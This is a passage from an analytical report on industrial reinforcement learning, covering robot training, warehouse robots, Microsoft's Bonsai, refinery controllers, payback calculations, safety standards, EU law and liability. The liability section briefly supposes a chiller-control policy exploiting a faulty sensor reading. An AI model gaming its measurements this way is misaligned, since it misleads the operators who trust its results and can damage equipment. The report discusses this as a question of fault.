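Here *o* is what the robot observes and *n* is the number of steps examined. Suppose the network predicts that a shirt needs 100 more steps, and ten steps later it predicts 80. The advantage is −10 − 80 + 100 = 10, since the robot has saved ten steps. If the second prediction were 95, the advantage would be −5.

Actions above a threshold get the label "positive" and the rest get "negative". The model trains on all of them, with the label as an extra input, and in use the label is always "positive". This lets the model learn from poor attempts without copying them. Human corrections always count as positive, which assumes the corrections are good.

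Amin and colleagues tested the method on folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes. After practice, the robot completed more than twice as many tasks per hour on espresso and the more varied laundry, and failed about half as often. Success rates exceeded 90% on every task except the varied laundry. This implies that the espresso success rate was around 80% before practice, so fewer failures can explain only about an eighth more drinks per hour. Most of the gain must have come from working faster, which human demonstrations alone would not easily teach.

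The robots needed less practice than those in the Google studies. For T-shirts and shorts, four robots collected 300 attempts in each of two rounds, without corrections, and throughput rose by 50%. Box assembly needed 960 attempts per round. Its throughput fell after the first round and then doubled after the second, so an owner who judged the method after one round would have rejected it.

In longer runs, the robot made espresso for 13 hours and assembled boxes for use in a factory. But during training, people still judged the results, stepped in and reset the scene. The robot learned in batches, gathering data under a fixed policy before engineers trained a new one. Engineers can therefore test each version before it goes into service, which avoids much of the problem of validating a policy that keeps changing as it works.

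RL can also refine only the most delicate part of a task. In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues keep the large model and train a small policy on top of it for jobs such as installing screws, fastening zip ties and plugging in cables. *Paper Notes: RL Token* (2026), a summary of that work, reports that the hardest phase became up to three times faster after at most a few hours of practice.

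*Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) reports a similar benefit from a different method, which uses feedback from a learned model that predicts what the robot will see. Average success on four real tasks rose from 43% after imitation to 75% after RL. The gain is impressive, but a robot that fails one attempt in four would be too unreliable for the warehouse in the calculation above.

### Handling robots in service in 2026

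Companies have put imitation-trained models to work before RL-trained ones. Physical Intelligence (2026) describes two customers that use robots daily. Ultra's robots pack online orders, and one ran for a full shift with 96.4% autonomy. If that figure is a share of time, a person controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. Weave's robots fold clothes in a San Francisco laundromat. Both companies have staff who take over remotely when a robot gets stuck. Their published results come from models trained by imitation.

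Including data from the customer Weave's own site in the model's early training halved the number of interventions per load of laundry. This suggests that unfamiliar objects remain a problem even for models that have learned from many kinds of robot. Companies with robots in service also have an advantage, since each intervention produces an example of how to recover from a mistake. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened a trial service that lets other companies adapt its models with their own data and run them on their own robots.

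Other suppliers report progress on the same problems. In *Nomagic puts an AI brain into live warehouse robots*, Constantin (2026) reports Nomagic's claim that a vision-language-action (VLA) model in live warehouses halved the interventions its robots caused. The number of interventions this avoids depends on how often the robots failed before. At 1,000 picks an hour, raising the success rate from 98% to 99% avoids ten interventions an hour, while raising it from 99.8% to 99.9% avoids one. Unfamiliar items are also no longer an absolute barrier to commercial picking. At the Swiss logistics company MS Direct, a Sereact robot picks products it was not specifically trained on, and PYMNTS's *AI Solves the SKU Problem That Stalled Warehouse Automation* (2026) reports that the robot paid for itself in nine months.

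The largest volumes come from simpler objects. Boston Dynamics' Stretch robots, which unload boxes from trailers and containers, have handled 50 million boxes and now move about 800,000 a week, according to *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (Robotics & Automation News, 2026). Boxes vary in size and weight, but they have flat faces and mostly keep their shape. The total shows that customers will buy handling robots in quantity when the task is narrow enough, but it is not evidence for RL in particular.

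Even an RL policy that grasped perfectly would have to fit into the rest of the warehouse. Amazon's stowing robots need conveyors, a wall of slots to hold waiting items, and a person who checks incoming stock, removes liquids and damaged goods, and feeds the rest to three robots. The robots must also report where they put each item, because a correctly stored product is lost if the inventory database has the wrong location. *How To Scale Warehouse Robotics From Pilot Projects To Full Production* (Podwojewski, 2026) lists system integration and visibility of operations among the priorities for moving beyond a pilot.

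### Why walking was easier

Legged robots that use RL reached customers sooner. In 2024, Boston Dynamics added a learned policy to the walking controller of its four-legged robot Spot. The policy adjusts the inputs to a model predictive controller, much like a supervisory policy in a plant. ANYbotics sells an inspection robot that walks with a policy trained in simulation.

A walking robot always moves the same object, its own body, and engineers know the masses and lengths of its parts. Its feet touch the ground at only a few points, so a simulator can calculate the contact forces reasonably well. The ground varies, but randomisation in training covers much of the variation. Simulating a soft toy between two books is far harder, because the toy's movement depends on how all three objects bend and slide.

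The reward is also simple to write down. A typical one has the form

$$r_t = e^{-\lVert v_t - v_t^{*}\rVert^2/\sigma} - w\,E_t$$

where *v* is the robot's velocity, *v*\* the velocity that the operator commands, and *E* the effort of the motors. The constant σ sets how quickly the reward falls as the velocity error grows, and *w* sets the price of effort. Designers usually add terms for smoothness and posture, but the simulator knows every quantity exactly. A fall is equally easy to detect, since the body touches the ground. No one has to look at pictures and decide whether the robot walked properly.

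Falls do no damage in simulation, and the software can stand the robot back up instantly. A simulator that runs 4,000 copies of the robot at normal speed gathers 4,000 robot hours in one hour, five times what Google's seven arms collected in four months. The trained policy can then run on the real robot without a reward signal or further resets.

| What training needs | Walking | Handling varied objects |
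|---|---|---|
| Realistic contact | A few feet on the ground, with known body parts | Many surfaces that may bend, slip or tear, on items nobody has measured |
| A way to detect success | Speed, direction and falls, all known to the simulator | Often a person's judgement, for example of whether a shirt is neatly folded |
| A fresh start after each attempt | Instant in simulation | On real equipment, someone may have to unfold the shirt or refill the bin |

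Herzog and colleagues make a similar distinction, noting that large robot-learning systems had mostly stayed in laboratories or in tasks such as walking and navigation, where the robot does not handle a wide variety of objects. The grasping study also fits this explanation. The robot had to handle objects, but dropping the object back into the bin both reset the task and tested whether the grasp had succeeded, and learning went well.

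Humanoid robots have to both walk and pick items reliably. The logistics company GXO plans to put up to 1,000 of Apptronik's humanoids in its warehouses over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). Even if such a robot walked reliably, its value would depend, like that of a fixed arm, on how fast it picks items and how often people have to intervene. Because it can fall onto a worker, it also faces safety standards that a caged arm can more easily meet.

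### Routing fleets of vehicles

In Amazon's warehouses, wheeled robots carry fabric shelves to the people or machines that fill and empty them. The robots drive on a grid of floor markers, which the software uses to track their positions. A conventional planner can give each robot a route and reserve the squares along it for the times the robot will occupy them. It then plans the next route by finding the quickest path that avoids existing reservations. This prevents collisions by design, though congestion can still slow the fleet.

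Repeated short delays reduce a robot's output. Hudson and colleagues report that changing the shelf at a stowing robot takes about six seconds, and that the robot stores eight items on average before each change. At 224 items an hour, adding six seconds to each change would cut output by 4% to 5%.

Routing has few of the difficulties that made handling hard for RL. A simulator can closely reproduce movements on a grid, software can measure every delay, and a reset takes no human work. But planning algorithms already route robots well, so a learned policy has less room to improve on them. Amazon has introduced learning into routing without relying on trial and error. In July 2025 it announced DeepFleet, a model trained on records of its robots' movements, and said the model would make the fleet's travel 10% more efficient.

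## Commercial products and the cost of each installation

Every company that sells RL to industry has to deal with owners who have little to gain from it because their existing software already works well. If cost was the main barrier, RL should have sold where the gains were large, even in dangerous plants, whereas refineries should have been among the last buyers if the main barrier was danger.

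### Microsoft's Project Bonsai

Two former Microsoft employees, Mark Hammond and Keen Browne, founded Bonsai in 2014, and Microsoft bought it in June 2018. Gurdeep Pall, the Microsoft executive responsible for the project, told VentureBeat a joke from the field that if you model a problem as reinforcement learning, "now you have two problems." Bonsai's software spared its users the work of designing neural networks and tuning their training, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Acquires AI Startup* (2018). An engineer divided a task into smaller skills. To train a forklift, for example, the engineer would start with lining up with a pallet, then add driving to the pallet and lifting it. The engineer stated the desired outcome, and the software chose an algorithm and worked out a reward.

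Microsoft opened Bonsai to the public in May 2020. The teaching tool was free, but customers paid for the computing their simulations used and needed a commercial licence to run a controller on real equipment. They also had to supply the simulator. Microsoft acknowledged at the time that building one takes a lot of expertise, and said that many companies used existing simulation software, such as Simulink or AnyLogic. Bonsai handled much of the machine learning, but customers still had to model their own plants, which had been a large part of the work in Darmstadt.

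The chemicals division of SCG, a Thai company, was the first customer to put Bonsai into production. It already had a simulator, and its own staff did much of the coding. The division used Bonsai to find a manufacturing procedure for a given polymer. This had taken experienced engineers several months, and Microsoft says it took a week with Bonsai. Siemens used Bonsai to calibrate machine tools and reported that this cut a job of more than two hours to 13 seconds. Both projects were mainly searches for good settings, which engineers can check before relying on them. Hammond described this as typical in an interview for O'Reilly's *Machine learning needs machine teaching*, although some customers used Bonsai for real-time control.

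PepsiCo's project was closer to ordinary process control. A Bonsai policy ran the extruders that make Cheetos, using camera measurements of each snack's length, density and curl. According to Microsoft's *Teaching intelligence*, Microsoft and a partner company, Neal Analytics, built the policy in late 2020 for a research plant. Bonsai was intended for plant engineers, but this project, one of its best known, still needed outside specialists.

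### Why Bonsai closed

In February 2023 Microsoft laid off a team of about 100 people that it had formed four months earlier to sell virtual models of workplaces, which it called the industrial metaverse. Most of the team came from Bonsai, and both of Bonsai's founders lost their jobs, according to Blockworks' *Microsoft Culls Metaverse Team It Created 4 Months Ago* (2023). Microsoft said customers would "see no change in how they are supported."

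Microsoft later ended the Bonsai programme, according to Jordan Johnson's reply to a user on the forum of the simulation company FlexSim, in the thread *Exporting Bonsai Simulator Package with Express License*. Johnson said the service would stay online for a few months while Microsoft met its contracts, and that there would be no replacement. Support stopped on 19 October 2023, according to Adminso's *Microsoft Cuts Off Industrial Metaverse Project ProjectAirsim and Shifts AI Strategy*, a repost of press reports.

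The most direct explanation comes from an unnamed person quoted in CoinDesk's *Microsoft Disbands Industrial Metaverse Project* (2023), who said Microsoft preferred projects that would bring in meaningful revenue sooner. CoinDesk and Blockworks both based their reports on the same article in The Information, so they are not independent sources. This explanation also applied to the whole metaverse team.

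Another explanation is that Microsoft moved its attention to OpenAI. Greener (2023), in *Microsoft Shuts Down Industrial Metaverse AI Projects*, infers this from the timing and because the same executive, Kevin Scott, had led both efforts. The insiders in Adminso's repost say that Scott lost interest in Bonsai as the partnership with OpenAI grew. They add that Microsoft had hoped Bonsai would draw industrial developers to its cloud and away from Amazon's. If so, Bonsai could have satisfied its customers and still disappointed Microsoft by selling too little cloud computing. The statement Microsoft issued that October was about AirSim, a simulator it was also closing, and gave no reason for ending Bonsai.

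None of these accounts mentions an accident or a failed controller. Microsoft was also retiring products that involved no dangerous equipment. One was Personalizer, which used RL to choose among options in an application. MSPoweruser's *Microsoft is retiring several Azure AI Services* lists it alongside two data-monitoring services. A general change in Microsoft's AI business therefore explains the closure at least as well as any problem with RL.

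The closure is better evidence about demand, since Microsoft would probably have kept a service that was growing quickly. But without knowing Bonsai's revenue and how many of its controllers were in use, outsiders cannot tell whether it lost money or was too small for Microsoft. A smaller company can survive on less revenue. Kence Anderson, a former Microsoft director for autonomous AI, co-founded Composabl, which sells a similar tool to process engineers. ManufacturingTomorrow's *Momenta Leads Investment in Composabl, Expanding Industrial AI and Autonomy* (2024) reports that Composabl found new investors. By 2025, it was selling through Microsoft's online marketplace.

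Even Bonsai customers with a trained controller on their own computers would have lost the software they needed to retrain it. Plant equipment often stays in use for decades, so buyers have to include the risk that the supplier will leave the market in the cost.

### Vendors that kept selling

Imubit sells mainly to refineries and reports more than 100 closed-loop controllers. It builds the simulator for the customer by training a neural network on the plant's records, then uses RL to train a policy in that simulator. The policy runs on a computer at the plant and sends setpoints to the existing MPC or control system every minute, within limits that the plant's engineers set. Buenemann, who works for Imubit, writes in *Myth busters* that the company retrains the policy when the plant starts operating in a new way, and that this can take one night.

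The records have to show what each setting does, which was the difficulty in the Trane trials. *Plantwide AI optimisation and beyond* (Legrande and McCloud, 2025) describes a further obstacle at Big West Oil, which runs a refinery in Utah. Legrande works at Big West, and McCloud works at Imubit. Big West had compressed its old data in a way that hid some of these effects, and had to change how it stored data before the project could go ahead.

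Big West chose an easy first task, a column with two settings. The column often flooded, which held back the unit feeding it. Operators could follow the policy's moves and saw an improvement within a day or two. Throughput rose by 2%. A later controller worked on diesel, which must not give off flammable vapour below a specified temperature. The refinery had kept a margin of 5 to 10°F above that specification, which wasted material it could have sold as diesel. Legrande and McCloud report that steadier control let operators cut that margin by about 4 to 5°F.

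Digital Refining (2025) lists results that two larger refiners, Delek and Marathon, presented at an industry conference. These public statements are better evidence that the controllers work than Imubit's own count. However, the refiners reported temperatures and percentages but not installation costs, so we cannot tell how much money the refineries made.

Imubit found its main market in refineries, even though they handle flammable liquids at high temperature and pressure. Refineries have separate safety systems, and many have model predictive control (MPC) that can receive a policy's setpoints. They also process so much oil that a small gain per barrel is valuable. Danger alone therefore doesn't adequately explain why RL has spread slowly elsewhere.

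Phaidra, Jim Gao's company, concentrates on data centres. Its policy uses the computers' power draw to adjust their liquid cooling before the coolant warms up. Phaidra's *Breakthrough AI-driven liquid cooling management* says this cuts the response delay from minutes to under ten seconds. Operators could then stop overcooling as a precaution. Much of the company's work is connecting to control systems from different manufacturers, according to TBPN's *Phaidra raises $50M+ Series B to build AI agents that autonomously run* (2025), a summary of an interview with Gao.

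The customers quoted in Phaidra's *Maximize resilience and token throughput across your AI factory infrastructure* mostly praise the software's monitoring. One likes the charts, and another says the software gives operators useful information in real time. Sacra, which researches private companies for investors, says an installation at the drugmaker Merck was successful and saved energy. The public evidence that customers value Phaidra's monitoring is therefore stronger than the evidence that its policies save them money.

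Trane, which took part in the chiller trials, bought the Canadian company BrainBox AI in early 2025. BrainBox's software predicts conditions in commercial buildings and adjusts their existing heating and cooling equipment. Trane already supplies and services such equipment, so it can offer the software without sending a separate team to each building. BrainBox markets its product as AI in general, so its sales are weak evidence about RL.

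Equinix, a data centre operator, gives the clearest statement from an owner that cost limited what a policy could do. *The Sustainability Stack* (Equinix, 2026) says the company kept the inputs to its RL model simple partly to reduce cost and complexity. Equinix still deployed the model, which adjusts only the temperature and humidity of the airflow.

### When a 9% saving pays for itself

The payback time is the cost of installation divided by the net yearly benefit:

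$$\text{payback} = \frac{I}{sB - M}$$

*I* is the cost of installation, *B* the yearly energy bill, *s* the fraction saved and *M* the yearly cost of maintenance.

Vendors rarely publish prices, so the costs in this example are invented. Installing a policy at a cooling plant takes 900 hours of specialist engineering at $150 an hour, and sensor repairs and connections cost another $35,000. The plant's own staff also have to help. Beyond Limits, another supplier of AI to refineries, asks each expert for two to four hours a week during setup. Five people giving three hours a week for 20 weeks, at $100 an hour, add $30,000, which brings the total to $200,000. Maintenance takes another 200 specialist hours a year, or $30,000. The plant pays 12 cents per kWh for electricity.

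The table shows the payback time for three sizes of plant and three levels of saving. The 9% saving comes from the university in the Trane trials. The 1.3% saving is what remained in the Brisbane simulation when the existing rule adjusted to the weather. The 3% saving is a hypothetical value between the two.

| Average power of the plant | Yearly bill | Payback at 9% | Payback at 3% | Payback at 1.3% |
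|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 kW | $0.42 million | 25.5 years | Never | Never |
| 2,000 kW | $2.1 million | 1.3 years | 6.0 years | Never |
| 10,000 kW | $10.5 million | 0.2 years | 0.7 years | 1.9 years |

At the smallest plant, a 9% saving is worth about $38,000 a year, and maintenance uses up most of it. To recover the investment within three years, an owner needs a plant that averages about 1,000 kW if the policy saves 9%, or 3,100 kW if it saves 3%. The table somewhat overstates the return for large plants, because a plant with more machines would cost more to connect.

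Standardisation can help the smallest plant more than a better algorithm. If a supplier could install the same software for $50,000 and maintain it remotely for $5,000 a year, the payback time at 9% would fall from 25.5 years to 1.5 years. But an owner whose existing rules are poor may do better to pay an engineer to spend a few days improving them.

Refineries can afford far more engineering because they gain from the product as well as from energy savings. Imubit's *Customers and results* gives a typical gain of $0.25 a barrel, which would be worth about $3.3 million a year at Big West's 36,000 barrels a day. If installation cost a hypothetical $2 million and support a hypothetical $500,000 a year, the refinery would recover the installation cost in about nine months. If the true gain were only $0.05 a barrel, recovering it would take almost 13 years.

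Those two gains are hard to tell apart because crude oil, prices and equipment all change while the policy runs. Imubit's *Economic Engineering* calls measuring the value "tricky" for this reason. Before a sale, Imubit offers a free estimate based on similar installations. Afterwards, it compares the unit's performance with an agreed period without the policy, according to Imubit's *Execute Optimization Strategies in Closed-Loop with AI Process Optimization*. The customer can check this comparison, but the vendor calculates it and it does not guarantee savings. Switching the policy on and off on alternate days, as at Trane's sites, would be more convincing where the process allows it.

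### Why successful trials spread slowly

Suppose a vendor has ten specialists who each work 1,800 hours a year, and every installation succeeds. At 900 hours per installation, they can complete 20 in the first year. If each site then needs 200 hours of maintenance a year, those 20 sites take 4,000 hours in the second year, which leaves time for only about 15 more installations. At 90 sites, maintenance would take all 18,000 hours, and the vendor could not add more without hiring people or reducing the work per site. Imubit's total of just over 100 controllers in about seven years averages roughly 14 a year.

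Customers are short of engineering time too. Refinery managers told Imubit that keeping the plant running is already a full-time job for their engineers, and that each AI project tends to become a multi-year programme. Besides cost, they were concerned about cybersecurity and reliability.

Large companies can spread the work over many similar sites. Meta built its own cooling controller and expects to use the same method in future data centres. Phaidra also benefits when customers build many data centres to similar designs. A refinery or chemical plant is more likely to be unique.

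Another solution is to let the customer's engineers do the work, as Bonsai tried to do. Imubit now sells a tool that lets process engineers build policies without programming, and Buenemann says several large energy companies already train their own. The tool builds the simulator from plant records, which gives these companies an advantage over many of Bonsai's customers, but they still need engineers with time to check what the model learned.

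## Safety standards, law and liability

Even a learned controller that would pay for itself has to meet safety standards, and someone has to bear the loss if it causes damage. An owner could refuse one on either ground. The standards are very strict for equipment that protects people and much less strict for equipment that only runs the process, so most suppliers of learned controllers have kept to the second kind.

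### What a protective function must achieve

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to a hazard. The general standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, and IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants. Engineers who follow these standards estimate how often a hazardous event, such as a distillation column bursting from excess pressure, would happen without protection, and decide how often they can tolerate it. They then assign the required reduction in frequency to one or more safety functions, such as closing the steam valve when the pressure crosses a threshold. That function includes the sensor, the logic and the valve, because a failure in any of them can stop it from working.

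Each safety function has a safety integrity level (SIL), which sets a range for its failure rate. If the function is needed no more than once a year, the measure is the probability that it fails when needed. If it is needed more often than that or works continuously, the measure is the number of dangerous failures per hour.

| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per million hours |
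|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 1 to 10 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 0.1 to 1 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 0.001 to 0.01 |

These figures apply to random hardware failures. Software mistakes do not occur at random in the same way, so the standards also prescribe how engineers specify, write, review and test software, with stricter methods at higher levels.

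IEC 61511 also limits how reliable designers can assume ordinary controls to be. Unless the control system itself meets the standard, they must assume that its failures could require the safety system to act at least once per 100,000 hours, or about once in 11 years.

### Three million hours without a failure

Suppose an owner wanted to use a learned policy as a continuous safety function and to justify it by its operating record. If dangerous failures occur at random at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in *T* hours is *e*<sup>−λT</sup>. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, the trial must last long enough that a policy with that rate would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

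$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T = \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

Demonstrating a failure rate of no more than one per million hours, the upper limit of SIL 2, requires a trial time *T* of about three million hours without a failure, or about 340 years on one plant. A single failure during the trial would raise *T* to 4.7 million hours.

The policy at Yokkaichi has a record of roughly four fault-free years, or about 35,000 hours. That record supports only an upper bound on the failure rate of nearly 9 per 100,000 hours, or one every 16 months, though the true rate may be far lower.

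A hundred identical plants could collect three million hours in under three and a half years, but a vendor such as Imubit trains a different policy for each unit, so a clean record at one refinery is weak evidence for safety at the next. A company that sells many copies of one robot is better placed to combine their operating hours. Retraining makes the problem worse, because a policy that changes every night has at most 24 hours of operation in its current form. The record of earlier versions counts only if someone can show that retraining does not introduce new dangerous behaviour.

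Engineers can show that a conventional pressure trip is reliable without running it for 340 years on one plant. Its designers use failure records from thousands of similar sensors and valves, technicians test it regularly by simulating high pressure, and its logic is simple enough to check completely. A rule that closes a valve above 12 bar has only one threshold to check, whereas a network with 50 inputs would have about 10<sup>15</sup> combinations even if each input could take only two values. Such evidence is largely unavailable for a learned policy, so its operating record matters much more.

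The calculation is much more favourable if the policy stays outside the safety function. The expected frequency of the accident is then the frequency with which control failures call on the protection, multiplied by the probability that the protection fails. Suppose the owner can tolerate the accident once in 1,000 years, an invented target. With conventional control, at the best rate IEC 61511 lets designers assume, there are 0.088 demands a year. The permitted probability of failure is

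$$\frac{0.001}{0.088} \approx 1.1\%$$

which is within SIL 1. If the designer credits the learned policy only with what its four clean years can prove, there could be 0.75 demands a year. The permitted probability falls to

$$\frac{0.001}{0.75} \approx 0.13\%$$

which requires SIL 2. The owner might need a second sensor or more frequent tests, but these are ordinary engineering. The designer can avoid the extra cost by limiting the setpoints so that none of them can cause the hazard. Either way, nobody has to certify the neural network, which is a good reason to keep separate safety layers as ENEOS Materials did.

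### What the standards say about AI and robots

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 does not prohibit AI, but it marks one use, correcting faults, as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above. Engineers who choose to use AI this way have to justify the decision.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also known as TR 5469, gave more detailed advice. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. A learned setpoint controller with a separate shutdown system is an example of the second. TR 5469 also classifies AI technologies by whether existing safety standards are sufficient, additional methods could make up the difference, or no known method could. As a technical report, it describes methods but doesn't set requirements.

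A successor, TS 22440, is meant to supply AI-specific requirements. ISO and IEC registered the project for *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*, which covers requirements, in May 2024. *Part 3*, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026. A supplier that wanted to certify a learned safety function in the early 2020s therefore had no finished set of these requirements to follow. This was a barrier only for suppliers that needed a learned policy to perform the safety function.

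The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. One part applies to robot manufacturers and the other to integrators, who combine a robot with a gripper, conveyors and guards into a working cell. The revision states functional-safety requirements more explicitly, incorporates earlier guidance on robots that work close to people, and adds cybersecurity requirements where an intrusion could affect safety. Typical safety functions stop the arm, limit its speed or force, or keep it within a permitted space.

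A picking robot behind a locked gate can use a learned policy to choose its grasps because a conventional interlock stops the arm if someone opens the gate. A bad grasp may break a jar but should not injure anyone. If the robot instead relied on a learned vision model to notice people and slow down, that model would be part of the safety function and would need far more evidence. Walking robots are harder to stop safely because cutting the power can make them fall.

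Japan took a more practical approach. In 2020, three government bodies responsible for industry, labour and fire safety issued a guideline on AI reliability in plant safety, which two people behind the Yokkaichi project had helped to write. The guideline distinguishes between the result the plant needs, the performance the AI component must have to achieve it, and the quality of the data and model behind that performance. How strict the requirements are depends partly on how serious an error would be and whether people could avert the harm. The guideline includes optimising plant operation as an example use.

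The guideline gives the owner and vendor a shared way to decide how much evidence is enough. It is voluntary and does not certify anything. The Yokkaichi case is some evidence that such a process can help a deployment, but managers were personally involved, so it is hard to say how much the guideline itself contributed.

### Three European laws and their dates

The European Union has the most detailed legislation on these questions. The main texts are *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation; the AI Act, which *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended and partly delayed; and *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) on product liability.

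| Law | When its main duties apply | Software that changes after sale |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | The manufacturer must assess foreseeable hazards from planned changes in behaviour, and the machine must not change its own rules in a dangerous way |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for products | Changes that the provider specified and documented in advance need no new assessment, but other substantial changes do |
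| Product Liability Directive | Products that suppliers place on the market after 8 December 2026 | A manufacturer that still controls the software remains liable for defects in updates and for failing to supply necessary safety updates |

The Machinery Regulation applies to robots and other machines with moving parts. It exempts machinery designed for temporary research use in laboratories, which would include the machinery used in many academic trials. A company that builds machines for its own use counts as a manufacturer, so Amazon would be one if it used its stowing robots in Europe.

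The strictest rules apply to safety functions that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The manufacturer must have an outside body assess these functions, even if the rest of the machine does not need outside assessment. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. The control system must also record data on safety-related decisions and keep them for a year.

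The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". Cristal Standards (2025), a consultancy, asks whether the term covers only systems that keep learning in service or also models that were trained and then fixed. This matters because most companies freeze a model before they sell it. A robot maker with a fixed vision model in its safety system could have to pay for an outside assessment, but only under the broader reading. A learned policy that only chooses grasps, with conventional protection around it, should fall outside this category under either reading.

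Retraining a policy does not automatically make the owner responsible for the whole machine. Under the Machinery Regulation, a change is a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk. It must also require new protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength. A new grasping policy that works within the old speed limits and guards would probably not qualify.

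### Performance optimisation under the AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, which include certain safety components. The 2026 amendments clarify that a system used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, automation or service efficiency is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

The exclusion fits much of the industrial RL in operation. If a policy that saves fan power makes a bad choice, the usual result is a warm room or a higher bill. A policy for a gas-treatment unit is harder to classify. It is meant to save steam and amine, but a bad setpoint could contribute to a release of toxic gas if the shutdown system also failed. The new wording does not specify whether to consider the controller's failure alone or together with a failure of the separate protection. If owners must assume that all protection fails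 too, the exclusion would cover little in a chemical plant.

The Act also lists high-risk uses, which include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not a chemical column that makes an ingredient for rubber.

For AI in machinery, lawmakers moved most of the duties out of the AI Act. The Commission must now write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety in standards work, says this change came at short notice and was contentious for a long time. A company designing a learned safety function in late 2026 therefore knows the general machinery requirements but not the detailed AI requirements that will follow.

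The delay also gives companies an incentive not to change their software. If a company has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling more units of it without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Lawyers may well disagree about whether retraining a network on last month's data counts as such a change.

These laws cannot explain much of the slow adoption before 2026, because their main duties had not taken effect. Some European companies may have delayed using RL in anticipation of them, but RL also spread slowly in countries where EU law does not apply. Older European rules already covered machinery and defective products, and they did not prevent the Darmstadt policy from running on real equipment.

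### Advice to operators of critical infrastructure

In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, other American agencies and partners in six other countries published voluntary joint guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment.

The agencies advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They also advise owners to set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control, and to check whether an established technology would do the job before buying any AI. They say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for such plants. They also warn that AI may not meet the safety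 standards infrastructure requires, and that current AI standards are mostly designed for office systems.

The agencies suggest human intervention points at safety thresholds, which is similar to how Google's cooling controller and the policy at Yokkaichi already operated. A strict interpretation of the guidance would return both systems to the advisory stage, but the agencies do not go that far.

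Their advice on networks could be more restrictive. They prefer designs in which the plant sends data out and the AI system has no permanent connection back in, since attackers could use such a connection. This works well for software that predicts when a pump needs maintenance, but a cloud-based controller, like Google's in 2018, must send commands to the plant every few minutes. Imubit avoids much of this problem by running its policy on a computer at the site. An owner with strict network rules might therefore reject a cloud-based controller but accept the same policy on local equipment.

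### Who pays for damaged equipment

Suppose a setpoint from a learned controller overheats a reboiler, causing $2 million in repairs and $3 million in lost production. These figures and the contract terms below are invented, but industrial software contracts commonly cap the supplier's liability and exclude lost production.

The owner's insurance covers repair costs above the first $0.5 million and lost production above the first $1 million, so the insurer pays $3.5 million of the $5 million loss and the owner pays $1.5 million. If the software supplier was at fault, the owner or the insurer can recover up to $400,000 from it, or 8% of the loss, because the supplier's contract limits its liability to one year's fees. If the insurer excluded damage caused by learned software, the owner would bear at least $4.6 million.

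Insurance can matter more to an owner than the supplier's promises. A large supplier might accept a higher cap on its liability in return for a higher price, but a start-up may not have enough money to pay a large claim, whatever its contract says. An integrator that connected the learned policy to the plant would normally be responsible for its own mistakes, such as entering a temperature limit in the wrong units.

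Fault may be hard to establish. Suppose a technician in the Trane trials had corrected the chiller sensor error that a policy was exploiting, and warm water had then damaged equipment. The vendor could have blamed the unannounced repair, and the owner could have blamed a policy that depended on a faulty reading. If the setpoint was within limits approved by the owner's engineers, the vendor could have cited that approval too. CISA recommends logging AI decisions under an identity separate from those of human users, which would at least show whether a person or the policy chose the setpoint. The agencies also tell owners to negotiate for details of the AI features and for control over when to switch them off.

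The new European Product Liability Directive would not help the owner recover the cost of the reboiler, because it gives rights only to natural persons and excludes damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes. The owner would have to rely on its contract, its insurance or other national law.

An injured worker is in a stronger position. The Directive treats software as a product, and a supplier cannot use a contract to escape liability to the worker. Normally the worker must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. If technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume it, provided the worker shows that it is likely. The supplier can still try to disprove it. This reduces the advantage a supplier might gain from a neural network that nobody can explain.

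A supplier can usually defend itself by showing that a defect arose after the sale. The Directive removes this defence for defects in software within the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer has control if it can supply updates. A vendor that retrains a robot's policy remotely is therefore responsible for a dangerous new version, and for failing to supply an update needed for safety. Courts must also consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning when they judge whether it is defective. A vendor could reduce its liability by selling a fixed policy and giving up the ability to update it, but many customers would want the updates.

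A robot maker that buys a learned component from a small company can agree by contract to give up its right to recover compensation from that company. If a defect in the component then injures someone, the robot maker pays the whole amount. Such terms make it easier for a start-up to sell its software, but a cautious manufacturer may refuse them.

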